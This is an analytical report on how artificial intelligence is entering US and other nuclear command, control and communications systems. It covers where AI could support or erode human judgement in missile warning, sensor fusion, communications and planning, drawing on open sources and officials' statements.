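# Using AI in nuclear command, control and communications while keeping critical human judgement

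## How nuclear command, control and communications works, and where people judge

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and links through which a state directs its nuclear forces. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, officers work out whether a launch is an attack, leaders confer about what to do, and radio networks carry their orders to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos. All of this has to keep working during and after a nuclear attack, so the United States has put some command posts inside mountains and others aboard aircraft.

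The United States is the best-documented case. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the country's nuclear command, control and communications consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Many are decades old, and the Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and replacing them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The replacements will introduce artificial intelligence (AI). General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, said that AI would speed up human decisions while a human stayed "in the loop". Whether that person can still question what the machines report depends on who questions those reports now and what they use to do so.

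Much of the detail is secret. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that the directives on certifying NC3 equipment remain classified. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) based their account in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* on open sources and inferred what some subsystems do. The sequence below is also reconstructed from open sources and inference. Its outline is well documented, but the exact powers of the officers in the middle of it are not.

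### What the system is for

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five essential functions of NC3. NC3 must detect an attack, give warning and characterise it by establishing what was launched, from where and at what. It must support adaptive nuclear planning, so that planners can fit options to the crisis as well as draw on plans prepared in advance. It must also let decision-makers confer, let the forces receive and carry out the President's orders, and let commanders manage and direct those forces throughout. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's own handbook lists much the same functions in different words: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

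Two competing requirements underlie both lists. Positive control is the assurance that the forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as ordered. Negative control is the assurance that nobody can use them without the President's explicit authorisation. Officials call the pair the "always/never" rule. The Navy's E-6B aircraft mainly supports positive control, because it can send launch commands to missile silos if an attack has destroyed the control centres on the ground. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons, mainly support negative control by blocking arming until someone enters the right code. According to Hays, the designers of these locks meant them to slow the process down and leave room for a last human check.

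Neither positive nor negative control, as Hays defines them, protects against an order that is properly authorised but mistaken. If a President orders a strike because of a false warning, positive control has held because the weapons go where the order sends them, and negative control has held because the President gave the order. Protection against such a mistake depends on the quality of the warning and on the people who assess it.

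### From a launch to an order

In the case of a single suspected launch of an intercontinental missile towards North America, the first sign is the infrared glow of a rocket motor. The Space-Based Infrared System, a group of US satellites in high orbits, detects this glow within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy. Computers on the ground search the satellite data for patterns that fit a missile. Saltini and colleagues write that if the heat signature or the path exceeds a preset threshold, the system automatically classifies the event and raises an alert. The crew reading the satellite data are the first people to judge the event, which software has already picked out and labelled. They can question whether it is a missile and decline to vouch for it, but they are much less likely to notice a launch that the software has missed.

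Large ground radars, at sites including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, then pick up the missile in the middle part of its flight, after the motor has burned out. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so its crew see a track with a position, speed and predicted point of impact. They can confirm that an object is flying where the satellite report implies one should be, or report that the radar shows nothing there.

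Requiring both kinds of evidence is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service gives the official wording as two independent sources "using different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellite sensors". The two are required together because a single cause seldom produces a false warning in both. A large fire gives off heat that an infrared satellite can detect, but radar would show nothing climbing towards space. Similarly, a fault in a radar receiver would not create a heat signal on the satellite.

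The safeguard has limits. Radar confirmation arrives later than the infrared report, so waiting for it uses up warning time. It also requires a radar that points the right way. Hays reports that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, leaving a gap that worries analysts. Radar confirmation of a missile from that direction could be late or missing. The sensors' reports are also independent only until one computer system merges them, and a fault in that system can produce a wrong picture even when both sensors work correctly.

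Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays suggests that infrared indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Both could be right if officials treat a call to the President as preparation and wait for confirmed data before formally concluding that an attack is under way. But then a President may begin considering a response based on only one kind of sensor.

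The merged reports go to the warning centre. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates data from satellites, radars and nuclear-detonation sensors, and its software works out each missile's trajectory, likely target and time to impact. Officers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, must then say whether North America is under attack. They can check the combined picture against intelligence and other sensors, and they can refuse to call it an attack. It is less clear how much they check by hand. Saltini and colleagues say people verify the automated outputs, but preconfigured software does much of the calculation because time is so short.

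The United States has traditionally kept this assessment separate from carrying out any response. NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, and Strategic Air Command, the forerunner of Strategic Command, would have carried out the response. Hays believes this separation reduced the risk of an automatic or accidental launch and eased the pressure to act immediately.

If the warning stands, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon links senior officers and officials over secure lines for a series of scripted conferences. In the first, they assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, which includes the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, among others. In the last, participants oversee the sending of orders. Participants hear an assessment and see summaries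 of the data, and they can decline to move to the next stage, as they did during a false alarm in 1979.

The President then decides alone. His advisers can argue with him, but he needs no agreement from them or from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this sole authority to a National Security Council paper of 1948 and notes that official guidance reaffirmed it in 2024. The President hears the assessment and the advice, looks at a set of strike options, and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. He may reject every option, or wait. The United States deliberately leaves its adversaries unsure whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first detonations or ride out the whole attack. Waiting keeps more options open than launching does, because although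 commanders can recall bombers, nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, depending on the missile's origin and path. Cortino and Murphy put the flight time of the first Soviet intercontinental missiles at under thirty minutes. Submarines can fire from much closer, and Hays says their missiles would leave "only minutes", without giving an exact figure. The President has only part of the time before impact to decide, because detection, radar confirmation and the conferences all happen before he hears the options. If he means to launch before the warheads arrive, he must also leave time for the order to reach the crews.

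If the President orders a strike, the National Military Command Center and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. The officers there see the President's authentication codes and judge whether the order really comes from him. They may refuse an order that fails this check, but not one that they simply think is unwise. Their duty to obey does not cover unlawful orders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, the system puts speed first once the President has decided.

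The launch crews are the last to judge. They compare the message with sealed authenticators, which are codes the military distributed beforehand, and two people must each confirm it and act. If the codes do not match, they do nothing. The message contains instructions but not the evidence behind them, so a crew with a genuine order cannot find out whether the warning was false. Submarine crews are the most isolated. They stay submerged and receive very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater, over a one-way broadcast that they cannot use to ask questions.

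Saltini and colleagues report that Russia, like the United States, runs a vast, ageing network under a single decision-maker, while China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. They add that India and Pakistan each give the decision to a command authority led by the prime minister. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home.

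### Systems that serve two kinds of war

Most NC3 systems also support conventional operations, an overlap specialists call entanglement. Some of the missile-warning radars are also part of US missile defences. Hays points out that the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which can carry a nuclear order, carry conventional traffic most of the time.

People usually worry about entanglement because a state that jams or destroys a satellite to win a conventional battle may also damage its opponent's nuclear command. The opponent may then read this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

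A second worry is that AI could enter NC3 without anyone deciding to put it there. The military certifies core warning satellites for nuclear use through a formal process, which tests whether a system performs exactly as intended even in extreme conditions. But newer networks of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, are going up faster than officials can decide how to certify them, and Hays warns that uncertified systems may come to contribute to nuclear warning. A program that the armed forces bought to sort conventional surveillance data could then shape a nuclear assessment, and a count of only the systems described as nuclear would miss it.

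### Rules, learned patterns and language models

The word "AI" covers programs that fail in different ways, and the difference matters to the officer who has to question them.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if the heat exceeds this level and the path fits a ballistic arc, raise an alert." The preset thresholds in today's warning systems appear to be rules of this type. Engineers can read these rules and crews can learn them. When such a system fails, it has usually followed a rule exactly as written in a situation that the programmer did not foresee.

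In machine learning, engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rule. They collect many examples, such as radar tracks labelled as warheads or debris, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program then gives each new track a score. It can pick up patterns too faint or complicated for anyone to spell out. But its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no crew can read as a rule, and its error rate on familiar examples is a poor guide to its error rate on unfamiliar ones. There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack, so the training data must come from test launches and simulations.

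A large language model is a machine-learning program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It can turn a mixed set of reports into a summary or a list of options in ordinary prose. It can also give different answers to the same input, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Readers can see from a score of 0.7 that there is some doubt, but they may not realise this when they read a well-written paragraph. They can check the paragraph only by going back to the reports it summarises.

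One NC3 system can combine fixed rules, learned classifiers and language models. A rule might raise the alert, a classifier might rate the track, and a language model might write the note that reaches the conference. The person reading the note would then be judging their combined output, with little indication of what each had contributed.

### What it takes to judge

Every step described above has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the process continues. This requirement does not ensure that the person exercises any judgement. An officer with one screen, no second source and no time, for example, can only pass on what the screen shows.

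Critical human judgement is more demanding. It means a person's informed questioning of a machine's output, with the ability to check it and reject it before it shapes an action. Four conditions have to hold for that to be possible:

- The person has evidence that is independent of the machine.
- The person has enough time to use it.
- The person is competent to interpret the output, which includes knowing how the machine tends to go wrong.
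- The person has the authority to reject the output.

This is the report's working definition, not an official one. It does not treat rejecting a warning as better than accepting one, since an officer who dismisses a true warning has also judged badly.

Each condition is useless without the others. Extra time does not help someone who has nothing to compare the output with, and a second sensor does not help a crew who cannot tell what it means when the sensors disagree. Authority is the easiest of the four to write into a regulation, but a person who has only authority can only guess.

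Securing the conditions for the President alone is not enough, even though only he can order nuclear use. He has full authority to refuse, but on the other three conditions he is probably worse placed than anyone before him in the sequence. He has the least time for what he must decide, he is unlikely to be an expert in missile warning, and everything he knows about the attack has come through the sensors, software and officers below him. He can ask the officers how confident they are, but he has no way to check for missiles himself. If the satellite crew accepted a wrong label and the warning centre accepted their report, he would receive the error as the considered view of his own military.

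The crews after him cannot correct the mistake either, because they check whether the order is genuine, and it is. So the four conditions have to hold at every checkpoint, for the question people there have to answer. The satellite and radar crews must be able to judge whether there is a missile, the warning centre whether there is an attack, and the conference whether the assessment is good enough to act on.

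These opportunities to refuse do not undermine positive control, because the conditions do not give everyone a say in everything. If they did, an adversary might believe that any doubtful lieutenant could stop a retaliation, and so fear it less. A launch crew has to judge whether the order is authentic, but it needs no opinion on the infrared data. It is fairly well equipped to judge authenticity, because the sealed codes are evidence that did not arrive with the message, the crew trains to read them, and its instructions are to stop if the codes do not match. Judgement is harder on the warning side, where officers must determine what is actually happening in the world. The machine's answer may be most of the evidence they have, and each minute of checking leaves the President less time to decide.

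## Where AI is entering the hardware and software

Computers have processed sensor data for warning crews since the 1950s. Early that decade, the United States began the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network for catching Soviet bombers. Its large computers took in radar data, tracked aircraft in real time and worked out guidance for interceptors. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of giant radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. According to Hays, its computers filtered cluttered radar returns and picked out possible launches, which was too hard for operators to do unaided. In the 1970s, the Defense Support Program satellites watched for missiles from space, and software distinguished rocket plumes from the background by their infrared signatures.

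Each of these systems changed what people were judging. A SAGE operator looked at tracks that a computer had assembled from echoes, and the radar and satellite crews looked at whatever had passed a filter. It was therefore hard to notice what a machine had left out even before machine learning.

Whether these systems count as AI, and therefore how far AI has entered NC3, depends on the definition. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, write that automation and AI, including rule-based warning software, have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. They also note that planners have historically preferred programs whose reasoning they could predict and verify. If AI means only programs that learn from examples, very few uses inside NC3 are documented.

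### What officials say is under way

Evidence for the use of AI can be sorted into four kinds. A use is documented when a source names the system and reports that people operate it, and under development when an official says work has begun. It is proposed when an official or analyst describes what AI could or should do, and inferred when outsiders conclude from indirect signs that it exists or soon will.

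The main official text is General Cotton's statement to the Senate in March 2025. He wrote that Strategic Command "will use" AI and machine learning and needed data scientists to do so. He also saw a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Both phrases describe plans, so the command has probably not adopted much AI yet. Saltini and colleagues point out that no earlier posture statement had given a section to AI and NC3. Mishra and Reiner contrast the statement with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised new technology for displaying and analysing data but did not mention AI. Officials have clearly become more willing to talk about AI, but it is harder to tell how much the equipment has changed.

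Cotton went a little further in a speech in October 2024, saying that the command was already developing AI-enabled tools to support decisions, with humans in the lead. In the passage quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an article on the defence news site TWZ, he named no program, contractor or delivery date.

Admiral Richard Correll has since taken over the command. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll told the command's annual Deterrence Symposium the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as separate efforts, so the remark does not show that AI is going into NC3. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he stressed the need for the United States to protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

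Outside analysts disagree about how significant these developments are. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear work continued, including on NC3 cybersecurity. Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

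Saltini and colleagues, writing a year before Scharre and Depp, thought it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI had already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI agreed to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has a classified arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate its own models. But these laboratories design and maintain warheads, so testing a language model there is poor evidence that one is running in a warning centre. The more cautious reading fits the public record better, though neither group of analysts could see a secret programme.

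### Sensors, terminals and their upkeep

In hardware, the best-documented automation is in radars. The AN/TPY-2, a transportable missile-defence radar that also contributes data to the missile-warning network, has to distinguish a warhead from the spent rocket stage, debris and perhaps decoys that soon accompany it in flight. Software that does this sorting analyses how the echo from each object varies over time, because a tumbling rocket stage reflects radio waves less steadily than a warhead spinning about its axis. It then labels each track. The crew can compare the label with the object's path, but they can hardly redo the sorting by eye, as skilled operators once did, because there are now too many objects and too little time.

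Saltini and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Raytheon, delivered a new version in May 2025 with software for more precise discrimination. The automated sorting is therefore documented in use, but it is unclear from the description whether it relies on written rules or a trained model. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for the same task, so the machine-learning version is under development. The large fixed warning radars have also received better digital signal processing, which doesn't necessarily involve machine learning.

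The evidence is weaker for satellites. The United States is replacing its infrared warning satellites and the ground system that processes their data, through a programme called FORGE that is supposed to improve data fusion. A classifier aboard the satellite could take over part of the ground computers' search and send down a short message such as "probable missile, this position, this time" instead of a stream of images. That would save time and need less radio capacity, which matters if an enemy is jamming the link. But some images would never reach the ground, so the crew could not review them. Hays mentions AI-enhanced satellite networks only in general terms, so a trained classifier aboard a nuclear warning satellite remains an inference.

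The United States has committed money to new satellites for carrying nuclear orders before deciding what AI they will run. In July 2025 the Space Force's acquisition arm awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites of the Evolved Strategic Satcom system, which should replace the current secure satellites by the 2030s. Hays says the design leaves room for AI to manage the radio links, respond to threats and detect anomalies, though these uses are still proposals.

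The case for AI in communications terminals can rest purely on inference, as one example shows. BAE Systems is developing a high-capacity data link for the US Navy that will share surveillance data and command messages among ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. The company's description does not mention AI, but Saltini and colleagues expect the next version to include it because of the link's technical specifications and Cotton's stated priorities. They may well be right, but citing the link as a case of AI in NC3 would present their forecast as fact.

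Maintenance looks like the most modest use of AI in this field. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed at a conference in 2025 that AI could study past data on communications systems and predict where they would need attention. The inputs would include temperatures, voltages and error logs. A program trained on earlier breakdowns would estimate each component's risk of failure from the patterns that tended to precede them. An engineer would then decide whether to inspect the component, so inspections would depend on predicted risk as well as the calendar. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among existing uses in NC3 but name no system, so the claim is hard to check.

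Even software that monitors the health of sensors can affect a nuclear warning. When two sensors disagree, the officer needs to know whether one of them is faulty, and the software's assessment will influence which report the officer believes. An error could lead the officer to trust a failing radar or doubt a working one.

### From a heat signal to a number on a screen

Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is happening. Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a bright spot over a known missile base. The figures below are invented, but the steps are common in fusion software.

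A classifier first examines a short run of images. It measures how bright the spot is, how the brightness changes and whether the spot moves, then compares these measurements with patterns learned from past launches, fires and glints of sunlight. It labels the event "missile" with a score of 0.8. The satellite crew then have a label to check, and can look at the images themselves if they have enough time.

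A few minutes later a radar reports an object in flight. The radar's software gives the short, noisy track a score of only 0.6. Before combining the two reports, the fusion software must determine whether they concern the same object. It projects the path of the infrared event forwards and tests whether the radar track lies within the margin of error. A mistake can be serious, because two unrelated events may merge into one apparently confirmed missile, or a single missile may appear as two.

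If the paths match, the software combines the scores. One standard method is to turn each score into odds and multiply them. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.6 means 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 6 to 1, or a combined score of about 0.86. The calculation starts from even odds of an attack and treats the two sensors as independent, and both assumptions are doubtful in a real warning system. The officer in the warning centre sees a missile symbol on a map with the figure 0.86 beside it.

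In another case, the infrared classifier is nearly certain that the object is a missile, at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. The radar's software scores it at 0.24, meaning it is probably not a missile, or about 0.32 to 1. Multiplying these odds also gives 6 to 1, so the screen again shows 0.86. The officer can't tell from that number that the two sensors agreed in the earlier case and contradict each other in this one.

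The rule requiring two kinds of sensor is supposed to reveal that contradiction. An officer who saw both scores would know to ask the radar crew what they had observed, but one who saw only the combined figure would have to suspect a disagreement before looking for it. The software may have done every step correctly and still removed the information a person needed to question it. A display could avoid this by showing the separate scores and tracks beside the total, though it would take a few more seconds to read.

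It is not publicly known whether any US warning centre uses a trained classifier in this way, but the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system is known to merge the sensors' reports automatically. Mishra and Reiner, citing a 2021 news report, say that Pathfinder, a NORAD program, also combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. NORAD previously kept the data in separate systems. Software now does part of the work of comparing screens and phoning other centres, and operators can assess threats faster. This description does not establish, however, that Pathfinder feeds the formal assessment of a missile attack, so it is better evidence of AI at NORAD than of AI in nuclear warning.

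Other work on fusion is less advanced. According to Hays, developers are exploring AI that would help tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. He also describes a more ambitious proposal for AI to continually divide tracking duties among US and allied radars and satellites, so that they work as one system even under attack or deception. The officer would then depend on the software to choose which sensors to point at the object as well as to combine their data.

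Unlike the classifier in the example, an anomaly detector is trained on ordinary activity and flags whatever departs from the pattern. This suits nuclear warning in that it requires no examples of real attacks. But it can only show that something is unusual. A rare weather pattern or a new type of civilian rocket may be as unusual as an attack, so the crew must find the explanation themselves. Saltini and colleagues propose anomaly detection as something current AI could do for warning data.

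### Moving and protecting messages

At the same conference as Rose, Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces. Routing software keeps a map of the available links, estimates how slow each one is and how likely an enemy is to have jammed or penetrated it, and picks the path with the lowest combined delay and risk. A trained model could make those estimates from recent traffic. The software's route would replace a communications operator's choice of channel.

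Neuman argues that the operator can no longer make this choice, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and a person could not tell which were compromised. If he is right, the operator cannot check the software's choice either. The remaining check is the launch crew's comparison of codes, which works whichever route the message took, so a bad route cannot make a forged order valid. It can still delay or lose a genuine order, including an order to stop, so the danger is mainly to positive control.

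In the same discussion, Neuman said a human should stay in the loop because data can be corrupted. AI is only as good as its data, he said, and if the data are corrupt there is no way of knowing whether the output is right. He wanted the human to make sure that the transmitted data were "exactly right", as TWZ quotes him. This is hard to reconcile with his description of an operator who cannot tell a compromised signal from a sound one. A person could check the data only by some separate means, such as a second channel or a call to the sender, and Neuman did not say what that would be.

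Saltini and colleagues describe two kinds of pre-programmed messaging system that are documented as already in use. One composes an authenticated emergency action message once a human has made the decision. The other reports the readiness of the nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units. Both appear to be rule-based programs.

Scharre and Depp single out one nuclear use of AI, cyber defence, as still moving forward. A defensive program reads records of network traffic, log-ins and file changes, learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. In the simplest arrangement, a security analyst investigates each alert, and the program only spares the analyst from reading millions of log entries. Hays reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, is going further by developing autonomous agents to secure critical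 military networks, and that such tools could detect a disruption, reroute around it and restore service faster than people could. These agents are being developed for military networks generally, and their use in NC3 is a proposal.

Speed matters in network defense because an intruder can do damage in seconds. But a program that can act without human approval might cut off a computer that was carrying warning data. It would be most likely to make that mistake in a crisis, when traffic surges, unfamiliar users log in and activity looks little like the normal days in its training data. Analysts might take a few minutes to restore the connection, which is a long time during a missile attack.

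### Intelligence, plans and targets

Before a crisis reaches the warning centre, intelligence analysts have usually spent days or weeks forming a view of what the other side is doing. One of the two main forms of AI entering this work is computer vision, which searches satellite images for objects such as mobile missile launchers or submarines in port. The program, trained on labelled images, draws a box around each suspected launcher and gives it a confidence score. An analyst then checks the boxes instead of scanning every image in full. Mishra and Reiner say that analysts use such tools to monitor nuclear-armed states, but they do not name a program that delivers the results to NC3.

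Language programs can sort diplomatic messages, intercepted communications and agency reports, look for signs of rising tension and, in the newer versions, write a summary. Mishra and Reiner write that NC3 organisations "could be and often are" applying them, which covers both proposed and actual use. Because no system is named, it is safer to label current use as inferred. The programs change the reading done by analysts and watch officers, who normally check the summaries. Checking a summary against its sources can expose a false sentence, but it takes much longer to discover that the program left out the one report that disagreed, because the checker has to go through every report.

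Cotton was most specific about planning. He said in November 2024 that if a President asked for something outside the prepared plans, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in "a couple of hours". He also wanted AI to help with surveillance products and with knowing the state of his own forces. He said his headquarters did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that takes charge of the missiles in the film *WarGames*.

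A planning tool of the kind he described would start from a database of targets, a list of available weapons and the President's aim. Software could then search through ways of matching weapons to targets, discard those that break a limit on range, timing or permitted damage, and rank the rest to produce a short list of options. Machine learning might update the target list as new intelligence came in, or estimate how likely each attack was to succeed. Saltini and colleagues expect targeting officers to review and approve any changes, using displays that show the data behind each priority. Cotton said that the command was developing decision-support tools, but the analysts inferred the more specific idea that AI would continuously rearrange nuclear targets. They based this largely on the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 review and on conventional targeting in Ukraine and Israel.

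Planners who spend two hours building an option learn which assumptions it depends on, what they ruled out and where they were unsure, and they can tell the President if he asks. If they receive a finished option instead, they have to reconstruct this, which takes longer than two minutes. The saved time would help judgement if the staff used it to examine the options, but not if everyone came to expect the President's decision two hours earlier.

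Hays also discusses two proposed uses of AI. During a crisis, it could simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that the staff had missed. After a first strike, it might combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which US forces had survived. Predictions of an adversary's reactions would be harder to check than missile detection, because radar can confirm or refute a predicted missile track within minutes, but no sensor can confirm what a foreign leader would do.

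### Entry through conventional systems

The Pentagon is focusing on non-nuclear uses of AI, in planning and intelligence analysis. This work could bring AI closer to nuclear decisions, because nuclear command also relies on planning and intelligence analysis. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning for Iran.

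The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance and reconnaissance data, so that analysts could detect objects sooner and targeting could follow more quickly. Hays treats it as a reference point for military AI in general. He also discusses Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to link sensors, weapons and command posts across all the armed services. Another of his examples is the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which uses AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Both programmes are meant for conventional war, but Hays considers the joint network's tools directly relevant to NC3 and says that those who modernise NC3 will have to align it with the joint effort.

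The route through intelligence is the most plausible. Officers at NORAD can check a warning against intelligence, and senior officials bring their knowledge of the crisis to the conference. Suppose a program like Maven flags mobile launchers leaving their garrisons. An analyst accepts the label and writes it into an assessment, which reaches the warning centre with nothing to show that a program produced the finding. If an infrared alert comes in that night, an officer who turns to intelligence for a separate opinion may be comparing one program's output with another's, and might not know it.

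AI can also enter through shared equipment. Saltini and colleagues describe the Navy's Consolidated Afloat Network and Enterprise Services, which connects the communications, sensors and combat systems aboard ships and submarines. It can pass new targeting data straight from a satellite link to the onboard system that needs it, without a sailor copying it across. This removes delay and copying errors, but also a person who might have noticed that something looked wrong.

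Missile defence may become another point of entry. Before his confirmation, Correll told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on requirements for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. Those requirements include threat warning and attack assessment, which is also used to inform a President whether the country is under nuclear attack. The shield's builders seem likely to use machine learning to track missiles because interception demands speed. If they do, its output could also reach the nuclear assessment, though this is an inference.

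The evidence for indirect entry is incomplete. Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally incorporated its battle-management system into nuclear operations. Sharing a satellite or a cable does not mean sharing data, since one satellite can carry a nuclear order and a supply request without either affecting the other. Most new software also still needs certification before it can run on the core warning systems. The claim is therefore well supported for intelligence, where conventional and nuclear staffs need the same facts about the same adversary, but mostly speculative for the joint command networks. Documenting a case for Maven would require tracing one of its detections into a nuclear warning assessment, which public accounts of the project do not do.

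### Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states

Far less is documented about other countries. Mishra and Reiner try to describe the AI in NC3 systems worldwide, but they name no AI program in Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India or Pakistan. They draw mainly on American sources, so this is weak evidence that no such programs exist. Saltini and colleagues compare several foreign command structures but do not cover their software. Most of what follows is therefore about the conditions under which these countries would introduce AI.

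Russia, like the United States, must replace old parts of its network while keeping the network running, so its engineers have similar opportunities to add new software. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if the leadership had been destroyed. Perimeter shows that Moscow was once willing to automate part of a retaliation, but it was built long before modern machine learning and is not evidence of the software Russia's warning centres use today.

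Saltini and colleagues think that China's simpler system gives it the capacity to field new technology quickly. On China's intentions, Scharre and Depp point to November 2024, when it publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. They call this a valuable first step and say much work remains. The agreement covers only control of the weapons, so it leaves China free to use AI in warning, intelligence or planning.

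Britain's one concrete link to the American programme is the warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which belongs to the US network and has had the same digital upgrades as its counterparts. A future classifier for those radars could therefore be installed there too. Neither of the Institute for Security and Technology's primers describes AI in the communications of British submarines or in any part of the French system.

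India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their political leaders and have less infrastructure than the larger powers. Saltini and colleagues report concern that this creates single points of failure. If either country introduced fusion software, it would have fewer separate centres where staff could notice the software's errors. Because the two countries are neighbours, missiles between them would also arrive much sooner than the intercontinental missiles the United States designed its checks around.

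## What probability and timing imply for AI-assisted warning

An officer who receives a missile warning has only minutes to judge how likely it is to be real. AI could make warnings more reliable and save time, or it could make them less reliable and slow the decision. No public measurements establish which it would do, but a simple probability calculation gives part of the answer and shows which of the missing facts matter most.

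### What AI could improve

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded conversation, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex". He expects it to help enormously with early warning and detection, and the only decision he would reserve for the President is whether to use nuclear weapons. Trained classifiers could discard more false signals before they raise an alarm, and faster software could confirm or rule out a missile sooner, which would give leaders more time to think.

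Sarah Mineiro, a defence consultant, argued for this last benefit in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). She said that because the missile's flight time is fixed, every minute software saves in sorting data and calculating flight paths gives the person deciding on a response another minute. She wanted AI mainly for classifying data and spotting unusual patterns, and was much less keen on having it help to write the response. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also says that faster processing could give leaders more time. Neither source estimates how many minutes AI would save.

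Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expects little benefit from using AI to speed up warning, because the American warning system is already highly automated. He proposes a program that would look for evidence that an alarm is false. In past false alarms, he points out, individuals prevented disaster by distrusting their equipment, often on little more than a gut feeling. A program trained on those incidents could give such a person a firmer basis for that judgment.

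### Shanahan's warning about false confidence

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led the Pentagon's first operational AI programme and later its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He accepts that AI could improve early warning. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that the public debate has concentrated on machines that launch weapons, the easiest danger to forbid. He is more worried that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide.

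Shanahan argues that if one model makes an error and another takes its output as data, the error can spread and grow. People under stress and short of time tend to trust machines too much, so they may not stop it. Much of the AI will also be outside nuclear command, in intelligence tools and conventional networks, and leaders may not know that it has shaped their view of the crisis. By the time they think to ask, they may have no time to find out. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

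Each step in this chain is plausible, but Shanahan documents no case in which all of them occurred. He acknowledges that no current simulation can fully capture nuclear command in a real crisis. He also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, which is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's stated hope of adopting it there. Shanahan quotes from the same testimony but omits that hope. Mineiro went further than Cotton and said that certified warning systems already use AI, and the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that warning sensors use simpler forms of it. Both may be counting older automation as AI. If Shanahan is wrong on this point, his concern is more urgent.

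Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied to Shanahan in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use, but wants AI to estimate how an adversary would react to each American option. In his illustration, a model predicts China's response to a conventional strike on a naval base, giving a 68% chance of large conventional attacks, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He writes that if models can predict reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

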